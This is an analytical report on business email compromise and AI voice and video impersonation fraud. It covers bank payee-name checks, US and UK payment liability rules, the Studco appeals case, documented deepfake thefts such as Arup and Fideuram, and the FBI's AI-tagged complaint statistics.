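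The FBI team can do things for the victims it reaches that they can't do alone. In August 2025 a group of home buyers wired more than $449,000 after receiving an email that seemed to come from their attorneys. They told their bank, and the real attorneys tried without success to contact the receiving bank. When the FBI team asked, the receiving bank confirmed that the whole sum was still in the account and on hold. The freeze doesn't depend on how the criminal deceived the victim, so it should work as well after a call from a cloned voice as after an email, provided the victim notices in time.

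### Rules that make banks check or pay

Payment rules can take effect before the money leaves. Regulators can require banks to check certain details of a payment, or make them share the loss and let them decide how to prevent it, and Britain has done both.

The UK's Payment Systems Regulator ordered the six largest banking groups to introduce payee-name checks, called Confirmation of Payee, by March 2020. It later extended the order to about 400 more firms, the last of which had until October 2024. From 7 October 2024, banks had to reimburse victims of authorized payment fraud up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost equally. Several large banks had already been reimbursing some victims under a voluntary code since 2019.

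The reimbursement rule does little for most victims of BEC. It covers only consumers, small charities and businesses with fewer than ten staff, and only for payments within the UK. A company the size of Tarn Valley Pumps would get nothing, though it may benefit indirectly. A receiving bank that has to pay half of a consumer's loss has a good reason to close mule accounts, which criminals also use to defraud companies.

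Payment redirection fell to a record low. Name checks probably explain much of the drop, but both rules were in force by then, and the figures can't separate their effects.

The euro area's name check, in force since October 2025, lets business customers opt out when they send many payments in one file, which is how many firms pay their suppliers. The European liability rule is narrower than the British one. A bank that fails to run the check can owe the customer a refund, but a customer who sees "no match" and pays anyway generally bears the loss. One year of operation is too short to show an effect on losses.

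The nearest equivalent in the United States is a set of new rules from Nacha, which writes the rules for the Automated Clearing House (ACH), the network that carries most American payrolls and many supplier payments. The new rules took effect for larger participants in March 2026 and for the rest in June. They require banks and the companies that send payments to have procedures for spotting transfers obtained under false pretenses, including by posing as another person or falsely claiming a right to an account. For the first time, the bank that receives an ACH payment must also watch for fraud.

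The definition doesn't depend on the medium, so it covers a cloned voice as well as a faked email. But the rules let each bank decide what to look for, don't require a name check, and don't change who bears the loss. They also don't apply to wires, so they would not cover Daniel's $180,000. There isn't yet a full year of loss data to judge them by.

### Studco v. 1st Advantage

In 2025, a dispute over $558,868.71 made it clearer who bears the loss under American law. In October 2018 Studco Building Systems, a metal fabricator in New York State, received emails that seemed to come from Olympic Steel, its supplier for more than nine years, with new bank details. Studco sent four ACH payments to the new account at 1st Advantage, a credit union in Newport News, Virginia. The account belonged to a longtime member who had answered a job advertisement and apparently believed she was handling money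 for a real estate business.

The credit union's software compared the name on each payment with the name on the account and generated a warning all four times. It generated hundreds to thousands of warnings every day, and nobody read them. Studco paid Olympic a second time. Investigators never identified the criminals.

A federal trial judge ordered the credit union to repay the money, finding that reasonable routines would have exposed the mismatch between the name and account number after the first payment. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision on 26 March 2025. Niemeyer (2025), writing for the court in *Studco Building Systems US, LLC v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union*, applied Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, the model law on bank transfers that the states have adopted. Under Article 4A, when the name and number on a payment point to different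 people, the receiving bank may rely on the number and has no duty to compare the two. It loses that protection only if it actually knows about the mismatch, not if it should have known.

Niemeyer gave two reasons why the law works this way. First, the ACH network handles over 33 billion transfers a year, and banks would slow the system down if they had to investigate every missing initial or reversed surname. Second, the law is fair because the payer dealt with the impostor and supplied the account number, and so was in the best position to find out whose account it was. The payer can still pursue the thieves, the account holder or possibly its own bank.

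As policy, the argument about harmless mismatches is weaker than it looks. The European check already distinguishes automatically between a near match, such as a missing initial, and no match at all, such as an individual's name in place of "Olympic Steel Inc". But the court had to apply Article 4A, which its drafters finished in 1989, when sorting thousands of names a day would have meant paying people to read them.

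A concurring judge, James Wynn, thought the credit union might have known. On 25 October 2018 a sanctions alert led it to cancel two overseas wires from the account, and its compliance manager opened an investigation. It accepted two more Studco payments, worth over $150,000, in November. Wynn still ruled for the credit union because he read the code as letting a payer seek a refund only from its own bank, which was JPMorgan Chase.

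Studco asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, arguing in its reply brief that the ruling conflicts with decisions of the Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court (Studco, 2025). The justices declined without comment on 6 October 2025, so the Fourth Circuit's reading stands (ABA Banking Journal, *U.S. Supreme Court declines to review Fourth Circuit ruling*, 2025).

This gives banks an awkward incentive to leave warnings unread. If nobody reads a warning, the bank isn't liable, because it didn't know about the problem. If an employee reads one and lets the payment through, the bank may face a claim. The new ACH rules work against this incentive, because monitoring for fraud requires a person or system to act on the alerts. Nacha, which wrote those rules, had filed a brief supporting the credit union.

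### Why the response took so long

**The victim bore the loss.** This explains the banks' delay better than it explains anyone else's. In a brief supporting 1st Advantage, the credit unions' national trade association, CUNA (2023), objected that the trial judge's decision would force credit unions to spend more on reviewing transactions to avoid liability. The objection implies that banks would check more if they had to pay for the losses.

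The explanation has limits. FinCEN noted in 2016 that some banks had reimbursed customers, so victims did not bear all the losses. Britain introduced its name check more than four years before compulsory reimbursement, so a regulator's direct order can work without a change in who pays. The explanation also does not explain at all why victims, who had a strong financial reason to make call-back checks, often didn't.

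**The payments code, UCC Article 4A, let banks rely on account numbers.** But the Treasury's 2016 FinCEN advisory listed as a red flag a wire whose named beneficiary is not the holder of the receiving account, which is very close to what happened to Studco two years later. Mealey's' *FINCEN Email Fraud Advisory Appears To Be Inconsistent With UCC Article 4A* shows that lawyers noticed the tension. A bank could follow both by crediting the account and then reporting the payment to the Treasury as suspicious. But that helps the police more than the payer, and a bank that doesn't compare the names won't find a mismatch to report.

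The code can't be the full explanation, because it only sets a minimum, which left American banks free to offer name checks. But a single bank would have gained little by doing so, since the check needs an answer from the receiving bank. Regulators or networks usually have to solve that sort of problem.

**Losses were scattered and embarrassing.** They were scattered at least early on. The January 2015 warning counted 1,198 American victims over fourteen months, fewer than two a month for the average state. An official at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta pointed out in 2016 that BEC made up less than 1 percent of the complaints to IC3 in 2014 but 28 percent of the losses. Anyone who ranked types of complaint by number would have missed it. The scattering probably explains much of the silence before 2013, but not any silence after January 2015, when the FBI had added up the losses and published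 the total.

There is less evidence that embarrassment kept victims from reporting. The SEC didn't name the nine companies, which suggests that they would have disliked the publicity. But victims filed 12,005 complaints with the FBI in 2016, about twice the number of reports that banks sent to FinCEN. If shame had kept most victims quiet, banks would probably have reported more cases than victims did. This comparison is rough, because banks don't have to report small sums and may fail to recognize the fraud.

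The FBI's scheme for passing small internet fraud cases to local officers, Operation Wellspring, gives some idea of how thinly the police were spread. In 2015 it ran in eight field offices, and officers opened 39 investigations from 165 IC3 referrals covering about 3,650 complaints, according to that year's FBI report. By 2018 it ran in 13 offices, but officers opened 18 investigations from 123 referrals covering 1,192 complaints. BEC complaints rose 2.6-fold over the same three years. The scheme handles all kinds of internet fraud, and the FBI may have been choosing its cases more carefully, but its capacity did not keep up.

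The freeze is the best evidence that it mattered to make someone responsible. Banks could already recall wires, and the law did not change in 2018, when the FBI gave a small team the job of calling the right person at the receiving bank. In its first eleven months, the team reported recovering three-quarters of the money it pursued.

### Did companies ignore good advice?

Officials could fairly reply that companies didn't follow their advice. The FBI's January 2015 warning already recommended the remedy, a telephone check on large transactions, and advised businesses to arrange it early in the relationship, which would have cost them almost nothing. The FBI published the warning less than sixteen months after it began tracking the fraud, and before losses rose steeply in 2017 and 2018.

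Studco was still not following it nearly four years later. The fraudulent emails came from an address ending in ".net" instead of the supplier's ".com", and the supplier, an Ohio steel company called Olympic, had supposedly moved its banking to 1st Advantage, a local credit union in Virginia. In the credit union's *Brief in Opposition* (2025), its lawyers stressed that Studco sent the money without telephoning Olympic. They added that Olympic could never have been a member, because membership is open only to people with ties to the area. The trial judge had used the same fact against the credit union, which knew its membership rules better than Studco did.

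The nine listed companies are harder to excuse, since firms of that size have auditors and finance departments. Sidley's *SEC Cautions Public Companies to Address Cyber Threats* (2018) quotes the SEC's judgment that the frauds "were not sophisticated in design or the use of technology". They succeeded because criminals found weak procedures and staff who could be persuaded to bypass them.

So the criticism of companies is largely right for the years after 2015. But it doesn't excuse the three years before the first warning, and publishing advice doesn't ensure that companies see it. There is no record of how many companies read the notices. The June 2014 alert was a short item in a bulletin that also covered fraudulent tax returns. Even a finance director who saw it would have had to rewrite the payment procedure and make staff follow it when a request seemed to come from the boss.

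Advice of this kind also protects only the companies that follow it, whereas a check inside the payment system protects customers who have never heard of the fraud. After the first of Studco's four payments, the credit union's software had recorded the mismatch and Studco presumably still had its supplier's real phone number, but three more payments followed.

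## Case reports: AI voice and video impersonation from 2019 to 2026

The earliest well-documented theft from a company by AI impersonation happened in March 2019, when the head of a British energy company lost €220,000 to a caller who sounded like his boss. That call is a reasonable starting date for measuring the response. The FBI took just under three years from then to warn companies about deepfake audio in fake meetings, and seven years to publish a count of AI-related complaints. Such thefts may have started earlier, since the security company Symantec told the BBC in July 2019 that it had already seen three cases of this kind.

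The table lists seven cases in which money left the victim's account. "None reported" may mean only that nobody followed the story up.

| Date | Victim | Who the criminals imitated | Channel | Taken | Recovered | Who says AI was involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | British energy company | Head of its German parent | Phone | €220,000 | None reported; insurer paid | The insurer |
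| Early 2020 | Hong Kong branch of a Japanese company | Director of the parent; a lawyer | Phone, email | About $35 million | None reported | Emirati investigators |
| January 2024 | Arup, Hong Kong | Finance chief and colleagues | Message, video meeting | About $25 million | None reported | Arup and the police |
| July 2024 to February 2026 | Companies in several countries | Chief executives and lawyers | Email, phone, video | $129 million (alleged) | Not stated | US prosecutors |
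| February 2025 | Massimo Moratti, Italian businessman | Defence minister | Phone | Nearly €1 million | Nearly all | Press reports |
| March 2025 | Multinational company, Singapore | Senior executives | WhatsApp, video meeting | About $499,000 | Recovered | Singapore police |
| February 2026 | Fideuram, Italian private bank | Group chief executive; a lawyer | WhatsApp, phone, email | About €95 million | About €53 million | Unnamed sources |

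### Three early cases

In 2019, the head of a German company's British subsidiary took a call from someone he thought was the head of the parent company, who wanted €220,000 sent to a Hungarian supplier within the hour. He recognized the voice, including its slight German accent, and paid. The caller rang back to claim that the parent company had reimbursed the money, then rang a third time to ask for another payment. The reimbursement hadn't arrived and the third call came from an Austrian number, so the executive didn't pay again. The first payment had already moved from Hungary to Mexico.

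Almost everything public about this case comes from the insurer, Euler Hermes, which covered the loss and described the fraud to the Wall Street Journal in August 2019 without naming its client. Its fraud expert believed the criminals had used commercial voice software, but nobody has published a recording, and a good mimic might also have fooled the executive. The case is solid evidence that an executive relied on a familiar voice instead of verifying the request, but weaker evidence about how the criminals produced the voice.

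In 2020, a branch manager in Hong Kong took a call from someone he recognized as the director of his parent company. The caller said the company was about to make an acquisition and needed transfers of about $35 million. Emails from the director and a lawyer supposedly coordinating the purchase seemed to confirm this, and the manager began sending the money. Investigators in the United Arab Emirates took up the case because the fraud touched the country, and they asked American authorities to trace about $400,000 that had reached US accounts. Forbes found the court filing on that request in October 2021.

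Some retellings describe the victim as a bank manager in the Emirates, probably because they confuse the country that investigated with the place where the manager worked. The investigators counted at least 17 people in the scheme and wrote that the criminals had used "deep voice" technology. The 2019 case has no such official statement, but this one appears in a request for bank records, without technical evidence.

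In January 2024, a Hong Kong employee of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a confidential transaction that seemed to come from the finance chief in Britain. The employee suspected a scam, but was then invited to a video meeting where the other participants, all fake, looked like the finance chief and several colleagues and confirmed the request. The employee made 15 transfers totaling about $25 million and discovered the fraud about a week later, after contacting head office.

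Hong Kong police said that the criminals had prepared the video in advance from public footage, so the fake colleagues mostly gave orders and couldn't really converse. Arup confirmed in May 2024 that the criminals had used fake voices and images. The evidence of AI use is better here than in the two earlier cases because it comes from both the company and the police. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) retells the case without naming Arup and wrongly calls the victim a financial institution.

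The employee's suspicion was correct, but it didn't stop the fraud because the employee had no way to resolve it without relying on the criminals. The criminals offered a meeting, and the employee accepted it as verification.

### Fideuram

Fideuram is the private banking arm of Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's largest lender, and manages about €450 billion. In February 2026 its chairman at the time, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Carlo Messina, Intesa's chief executive. Corriere della Sera broke the story in September. According to *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026), il Giornale's summary of the Corriere report, the supposed Messina said he needed urgent transfers for a foreign deal and that for technical reasons they had to go through Fideuram's treasury. The total was close to €100 million, which Il Post describes as normal for a deal of that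 type.

The chairman then got a phone call from someone who sounded like the managing partner of the Italian office of A&O Shearman, a large international law firm. He knew this lawyer personally and recognized the voice. Follow-up emails that appeared to come from the firm gave the names of companies and their account details. The chairman told his finance director to pay, and about €95 million ($108 million) went out, mostly to China and Hong Kong, all without the real lawyer's knowledge.

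The chairman had heard the same story through three channels, and the criminals controlled all three. No report mentions anyone calling Messina back to check, though a call would presumably have ended the fraud. The finance director was a second person in the chain, but his instruction came from the real chairman, so he could have stopped the payment only by questioning the deal. Europe's payee-name check would have helped little because it doesn't cover banks in China or Hong Kong.

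Fideuram's internal controls raised an alarm only after the money had gone. One Chinese bank blocked more than €40 million and sent it back. Milan prosecutors, working with colleagues in Lisbon through the EU's judicial agency Eurojust, found another €13 million in a Portuguese bank, and a judge ordered its seizure. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) cites two sources who put the recovered sum at about €53 million and the missing sum, which the criminals had passed through other accounts and converted into cryptocurrency, at about €36 million. Those figures add up to €89 million, which leaves about €6 million of the stolen money unexplained. Rounding may account for the gap, since il Giornale reports "more than" €40 million returned from China and "at least" €36 million still missing.

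By these figures Fideuram recovered 56 percent of the money, which is a good result for a transfer abroad. The FBI's team froze 52 percent of the money in its international cases in 2025, and victims usually get back less than the authorities freeze. A private bank that notices quickly and can telephone other banks directly has an advantage over most companies.

The loss itself is fairly well established. Zazoom's *Truffato l'ex presidente di Fideuram Spillati 95 milioni con IA e Whatsapp* (2026), an aggregator's summary of a report in the newspaper La Verità, mentions a provision of €38 million in the bank's accounts for the first half of 2026, outside ordinary operations, up from zero a year earlier. That is close to the missing sum, but a short secondhand summary is only a lead.

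The use of AI is less certain. The claim rests on press reports and unnamed sources, Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment to Reuters, and nobody has published a recording or a technical analysis. Voice cloning is still the most likely explanation, because the caller had to convince someone who knew the real lawyer, and a managing partner who speaks at conferences leaves plenty of audio online. But the reports describe a cloned voice only for the lawyer. The fraud began with a text message in the chief executive's name, which anyone could have typed.

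Milan prosecutors are investigating a foreign national who lives outside Europe. They are not investigating the chairman, who resigned in March, citing personal reasons.

### The New York indictment

On November 5, 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment accusing Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit of belonging to a group that took more than $129 million from companies around the world by imitating executives and lawyers. No court has tested the allegations, and the three are presumed innocent. Police arrested two of them in Spain and one in Britain between June and September, and the United States is seeking their extradition. Lawyers for Soall and Sheetrit had not replied to the Associated Press when it published its story, which ABC News carried as *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), and it was unclear whether Hazan had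 a lawyer.

The Justice Department's press release, *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), uses "super intelligence", or "SI", where news reports write "AI". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, but prosecutors describe software that imitates voices and faces. The wording seems to be confined to the release. The indictment uses "artificial intelligence", according to Brinsa's *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money*, a blog post that quotes it at length. The release doesn't name the tools or explain how the imitation worked in practice, as Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) points out.

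*Three Charged in $129 Million AI CEO Impersonation Scheme* (Smith, 2026) describes an alleged scheme that ran from July 2024 to February 2026. The group usually approached accounting employees who could approve large wires. They first sent an email that seemed to be from the chief executive, asking for help with a confidential deal. *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) reports that some of these messages arrived through electronic signature services such as DocuSign. The group could then follow up with a phone or video call, using AI to imitate the executive's voice and sometimes the face. The supposed executive then referred the employee to another member of the group posing as an outside lawyer, who eventually gave the payment instructions.

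The lawyers' names were generally real, and their firms were often among the 50 largest in the world, so an employee who looked a lawyer up would usually have found a real person with a real practice. Prosecutors say that Soall mostly played British lawyers and worked from a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". Brinsa quotes a passage for employees who ask whether anyone else has signed a nondisclosure agreement. The supposed lawyer was to reply that the chief executive had expected the question and that nobody else had signed yet, which implied that the employee could not consult any colleague.

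Prosecutors itemize six losses:

- a financial technology company in Britain: $11,578,474
- a pet food company in Florida: $5,242,747
- a hospital system in Missouri: $4,829,580
- a mutual fund company in Massachusetts: $4,639,918
- a hospital system in California: $2,968,497
- a bank in Rhode Island: $2,684,580

They total $31.9 million, a quarter of the alleged $129 million. The public can't tell from the release who lost the other $97 million.

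The indictment also gives a rough count of targets, which is rare in this field. The Associated Press reported that the group targeted thousands of companies. If the unnamed victims lost as much on average as the six named ones, about $5.3 million each, there were about 24 victims. Out of at least 2,000 targets, that is a success rate of about 1 percent. The number of victims could be much higher, because prosecutors may have named the victims with the larger losses. Even so, most attempts probably failed, and few of those failures have left a public trace.

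The money went to accounts in at least nine countries. Li (2026), in *Three men charged in $130M AI impersonation scheme*, lists Austria, Greece, Portugal, Slovakia, Spain, China, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. The group then converted the money into cryptocurrency. Prosecutors haven't announced whether any of it has been recovered. They say that Hazan, whom they accuse of laundering the proceeds, boasted of laundering more than $400 million in three years, three times the alleged takings of the whole scheme. He may have been exaggerating, but if the boast is even half true, the same laundering service was handling money from other crimes. Police who break up one impersonation group may therefore leave its launderers in place, while catching the launderers may disrupt several groups at once.

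### A false minister and a video call in Singapore

In February 2025 a caller who sounded like Guido Crosetto, the Italian defence minister, asked Massimo Moratti, a former president of the football club Inter and of the oil refiner Saras, to help pay a ransom for journalists kidnapped in the Middle East. The journalists didn't exist, but according to L'Unione Sarda's *Fraud in the name of Minister Crosetto*, Moratti made two transfers of just over €470,000 each to an account in the Netherlands. The banks cooperated to block the money there, and Espansione TV (2025), a local broadcaster, reported that about €980,000 was being returned to him. The two totals differ slightly, but both sources agree that the authorities had secured the money within days.

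The same group approached some of the best-known people in Italian business, including Giorgio Armani, Prada's Patrizio Bertelli, Marco Tronchetti Provera and the family that owns the Esselunga supermarkets (ANSA, 2025). Investigators had found only one person who paid. The reports call the others "victims" or "targets" without explaining why they didn't pay, so we can learn almost nothing from these failed attempts about which checks work. Moratti was also a private individual, so no finance department reviewed the transfer.

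The Singapore case looks more like Arup's. In March 2025, according to the city's police, a finance director joined a video meeting with people who appeared to be the company's senior executives and sent about $499,000 to an account in Hong Kong. The director became suspicious when the supposed executives asked for another $1.4 million, and police in Singapore and Hong Kong recovered the first payment. Arup's employee had made transfers for about a week before discovering the fraud.

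### Attempts that failed

On October 8, 2024, an employee of a New York investment bank received one of the emails at the center of the indictment, with a nondisclosure agreement attached and the name of a lawyer to call. The employee authorized a wire of about $2.85 million, but the bank's back office stopped it. Brinsa notes that prosecutors mention the back office in half a sentence and don't explain why it stepped in. A month later the Rhode Island bank lost nearly the same amount to the same approach.

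The missing reason matters because these two cases are about as close to a controlled comparison as the case reports offer. The group targeted two banks a month apart and fooled an employee at each. The New York bank had a department that could hold a payment after someone with authority had approved it. The Rhode Island bank may have had one too, which missed the problem or received a more convincing story. Still, the New York staff were probably never on the calls, in which case they can hardly have caught the fake by listening to it.

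Near misses have been reported at three other companies. In July 2024, according to Bloomberg, a Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages about a confidential acquisition from someone posing as the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The sender told him to expect a nondisclosure agreement from a lawyer. Someone then called him, imitating Vigna's southern Italian accent well. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

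In April 2024, the password manager company LastPass reported that an employee had received WhatsApp calls, texts and a voicemail in the cloned voice of its chief executive. The employee ignored them and told the security team, because executives didn't use WhatsApp for business and the urgency looked suspicious.

Wiz, another security company, is an exception to the general pattern because its employees detected a fake by ear. Its chief executive, Assaf Rappaport, said in October 2024 that dozens of employees had received a voice message in his voice that asked for their login details, and that they realized it was fake because it sounded wrong. The criminals had apparently built the clone from a conference talk, and he sounds different on stage. The employees had also heard his real voice often. A cloned outside lawyer whom the victim met twice a year would be harder to detect by ear.

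In the other failed attempts, someone checked something other than the voice. At Ferrari it was a piece of shared knowledge, and at LastPass it was whether the message had come through a normal channel. The British executive in 2019 refused the second payment because the promised reimbursement hadn't arrived and the phone number was wrong. As far as the reports show, he never doubted the voice.

### What recurs

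The lawyer is the most persistent false identity in these cases. In 2015 the FBI described criminals who posed as lawyers, and an imitated or invented lawyer appears in the 2020 theft, the Fideuram case, the New York indictment and the attempt to defraud Ferrari.

The lawyer role helps a criminal in several ways. A lawyer has a respectable reason to demand secrecy, especially when the supposed deal involves a listed company. The lawyer can also handle the details of the payment, so the imitation of the boss has to last only a few minutes. Finally, the lawyer gives the employee somebody to check with, and Brinsa observes that a lawyer who already knows about the deal can sound like an independent person vouching for it. An employee who calls the lawyer may believe that she has verified the request. To actually verify it, she would have to call the law firm's published number and ask for the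 lawyer by name, or make a call-back check with her own chief executive.

An earlier Italian case shows that this kind of fraud doesn't require AI. il Giornale mentions €18 million lost by the engineering group Maire Tecnimont as a precedent for Fideuram. India's Economic Times reported that in November 2018, people posing as the group's chief executive, a Swiss lawyer and other senior staff held a series of conference calls with the head of its Indian subsidiary about a secret acquisition in China. They said regulations prevented the group from paying from Italy, and the subsidiary sent about $18.6 million to Hong Kong in three transfers within a week. The Fideuram fraud used a cloned voice and involved a different amount, but was otherwise the same, with the same excuse for using a subsidiary's money, a confidential foreign deal, a lawyer on the telephone and accounts in Hong Kong.

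Ordinary actors can take tens of millions of dollars in a fraud of this type, so it would be a mistake to credit AI with the whole €95 million. il Giornale argues that the cloned voice makes Fideuram a qualitative leap from the earlier Italian cases, and the argument has some merit. Fideuram's chairman knew the lawyer personally, so without cloning the group would have had to find an actor who could fool someone familiar with the lawyer's voice. Voice cloning lets criminals imitate more people, including the victim's own acquaintances, if enough audio of them exists. The Fideuram criminals cloned the lawyer's voice and impersonated the chief executive only in text.

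Criminals also tend to ask for more money, and this often thwarts them. A second request exposed the fraud in Singapore and ended it in the British case. The group that had defrauded Moratti asked him for nearly €1 million more, and ANSA reported that he went to the authorities instead. Arup made 15 transfers, and Studco made four. Even if employees won't question the boss's first urgent payment request, a company could require a call-back before a second payment to the same new account. It would still lose the first sum, but at Arup that would have been less than a tenth of the total if the transfers were of similar size.

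Reporting the fraud quickly also seems to matter a good deal for recovering the money. The victims in Singapore and Italy who got most of their money back reported the fraud while the money was still in a bank. Fideuram recovered what it found in Chinese and Portuguese accounts but has so far lost the money that was moved into cryptocurrency. The FBI and the US Treasury have seen the same pattern in email fraud.

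### Why publicized cases mislead

Large losses are more likely to make the news, so the cases in the table overstate the typical loss by a factor of ten or more, and probably much more. The six victims itemized in New York lost an average of $5.3 million each, 43 times the average loss per BEC complaint to the FBI in 2025. Fideuram's €95 million is more than a third of all the fraud that Italy's cybercrime police recorded in 2025, which was a little over €269 million according to the Bank of Italy's financial intelligence unit (UIF, 2026).

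Victims seldom disclose these cases themselves. The 2019 case came from an insurer, the 2020 case from a court filing, Fideuram's from a newspaper, and the American ones from prosecutors. Arup confirmed its loss only after the Hong Kong police had described the case without naming the company. A company that loses $80,000 to a cloned voice and tells nobody will not appear in any such list. Failed attempts are reported at least as selectively, but for different reasons. LastPass and Wiz sell security, so reports that their staff recognized the fraud do them no harm. A bookkeeper who calls the boss back and learns that the request is false has also prevented a fraud, as Ferrari's executive did, but no newspaper will report it. The cases therefore probably understate how often simple checks work.

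They also come out late and irregularly, which makes them a poor guide to growth. Forbes reported the 2020 theft some 21 months after it happened. Fideuram's loss took seven months to reach the press, and the New York scheme allegedly began more than two years before the indictment became public. The table shows few cases until 2024 and many afterwards. Some of that increase is probably real, since the tools have become cheaper and better. But reporters and investigators also look for AI more than they did in 2020, when a victim who heard a familiar voice might have concluded that the caller was a skilled mimic. Because reports come out late, most thefts from 2026 are still unknown, so a low count in the final year of a list like this is little evidence of a decline.

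Case reports can miss the use of AI or wrongly claim it. Some victims never suspect a synthetic voice. Others have reason to blame AI, because an employee fooled by a convincing deepfake looks less careless than one fooled by a text message. Insurers, security vendors and police also get more attention for stories about AI. No one has released a recording from any of the seven thefts for outsiders to test. The evidence is better for the Arup and New York cases than for the others, and if the New York case goes to trial, prosecutors may have to explain publicly which tools the group used and how well they worked.

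A single case can set a minimum for losses. In the FBI's figures for 2025, complaints that mention AI accounted for roughly $30 million, about 1 percent of BEC losses. The New York scheme allegedly took $129 million over 20 months, an average of about $77 million a year. Part of that came from companies outside the United States, including at least $11.6 million from Britain, and the thefts may have been concentrated in 2024. Even so, if the allegations are accurate, the two figures are hard to reconcile unless most of the money came from abroad or many American victims didn't complain or complained without mentioning AI.

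## Complaint counts and studies of offenders: how widely AI impersonation is used

In 2025 the FBI's complaint center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned artificial intelligence, with adjusted losses of $893 million. Business email compromise (BEC) made up 135 of those complaints and $30.3 million of the losses. These were 0.5 percent of the year's BEC complaints and 1 percent of the $3 billion that BEC victims lost. The average loss in the 135 cases was about $224,000, compared with $123,000 for BEC as a whole.

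The FBI has no AI figures for earlier years, so until its 2026 figures come out, the count can only help to show how common AI impersonation is now, not how fast it is growing.

### How the AI-related tag works

The FBI calls the tag a "descriptor", which an analyst can add to a complaint after choosing its crime type. The AI descriptor applies when the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". According to PPC Land, a news site for the advertising trade, analysts used it only when the person filing referred to AI directly. The tag therefore records what victims wrote, and victims can miss AI that was used or report AI that wasn't.

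A victim who never suspects a synthetic voice doesn't mention AI in the complaint, so the analyst has nothing to label as AI-related. Victims who want the money frozen also have to file within hours or days, usually before anyone has worked out how the criminals produced the voice. The FBI notes that its labels can change as an investigation proceeds, but doesn't say how often analysts go back to add the AI label.

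The tag can also overstate the use of AI, because it covers complaints in which the victim only guesses that a chatbot wrote the email. In its description of AI in BEC, the FBI mentions chatbot-written emails before voice cloning, and it doesn't publish separate figures for the two.

A comparison with other frauds shows how far the tag is from measuring impersonation.

| Crime type | AI-tagged complaints | Share of that type's complaints | AI-tagged losses | Share of that type's losses |
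|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Employment fraud | 691 | 2.8% | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Romance fraud | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Fake technical support | 574 | 1.2% | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | 0.8% | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
| BEC | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| All complaints | 22,364 | 2.2% | $893.3 million | 4.3% |

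The tag seems to be a poor guide to impersonation. BEC and government impersonation both depend on posing as a person or office the victim trusts, yet they have the lowest rates of tagged complaints in the table. Investment fraud has the highest rate and 71 percent of the tagged losses. The FBI attributes this to AI-written conversations and faked videos of celebrities and executives, which is plausible. But a victim who put money into a fake "AI trading" program would also mention AI, whether or not the criminals used any.

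The bureau also compares $632 million in AI-tagged investment losses with more than $8 billion in total investment losses. This gap doesn't show how many victims failed to recognize AI, because it would look the same if most of the schemes had used none. The bureau argues that it demonstrates that many victims don't realize how far AI may be involved. That claim is probably true anyway, since a victim can't tell who or what wrote a text message.

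Employment fraud may have a fairly high rate for a different reason, which is that interviewers have a better chance of noticing a fake. An interviewer watches one face for half an hour in order to judge the person, unlike an accountant who gets a two-minute call from the boss. The FBI describes online job interviews in which the applicant's lips don't match the words, or a cough has no matching movement.

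One figure in the report mainly concerns voice cloning. Victims lost just over $5 million to "distress" scams, in which the criminal imitates a relative in trouble. That is far less than the $893 million, though both figures leave out victims who did not suspect AI was used.

### Totals that don't add up

Every tagged complaint has a crime type, so the FBI's table of AI complaints by type should add up to 22,364. Its rows add up to 13,496 complaints and $798.6 million, which leaves out 40 percent of the complaints and 11 percent of the losses. The main table of crime types also falls short, by about 24 percent of complaints and 3 percent of losses. The bureau explains neither gap. The missing AI complaints average about $10,700 in losses, so they may be the smaller and vaguer ones that analysts couldn't classify.

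The gap probably matters little for BEC. If the missing complaints concerned BEC as often as the listed ones did, the AI-tagged count would rise from 135 to about 224 and the losses from $30.3 million to about $34 million. AI-tagged complaints would still account for around 1 percent of both BEC complaints and BEC losses.

The report is also inconsistent about AI-related complaints that involved cryptocurrency. One table gives 7,623 complaints with losses of $659 million, and another gives 8,712 complaints with losses of $742 million. The bureau may have run the two counts on different days, since it warns that its statistics are an assessment at one point in time. Either way, the second and third digits of the report's AI figures are not very reliable.

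The $224,000 average deserves similar caution because it rests on so few cases. If one of the 135 victims lost $13.8 million, and thefts of that size do happen, the other 134 lost the same on average as ordinary BEC victims. The average could also be high because criminals save cloned voices for bigger targets, or because companies investigate large losses more thoroughly and are more likely to find out that AI was involved. The published figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

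### A range for the true share

The AI-tagged share is a starting point for estimating the real one, but it needs two corrections. Some of the 135 complaints presumably involved AI-written text and nothing else, which means the figure should come down. Many victims of AI impersonation presumably didn't mention AI, which means it should go up. So:

real share = tagged share × *p* ÷ *m*

Here *p* is the proportion of tagged BEC complaints that really involved a synthetic voice, image or video, and *m* is the proportion of AI impersonation victims who mention AI when they complain. Nobody has measured either, so the values below are guesses that deliberately cover a wide range.

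| Case | *p* | *m* | Share of BEC losses | Losses in 2025 | Complaints in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 50% | 1% | $30 million | 135 |
| Middle | 75% | 25% | 3% | $91 million | 405 |
| High | 100% | 10% | 10% | $303 million | 1,350 |

In the middle case, a quarter of the tagged complaints concern only AI-written text, and one victim in four mentions AI, which gives 1% × 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3%. The calculation assumes that victims of AI impersonation complain to the FBI as often as other BEC victims do, and that the unnoticed cases cost as much as the noticed ones. If companies investigate large losses more thoroughly, the unnoticed cases were smaller and the estimated share of losses is too high.

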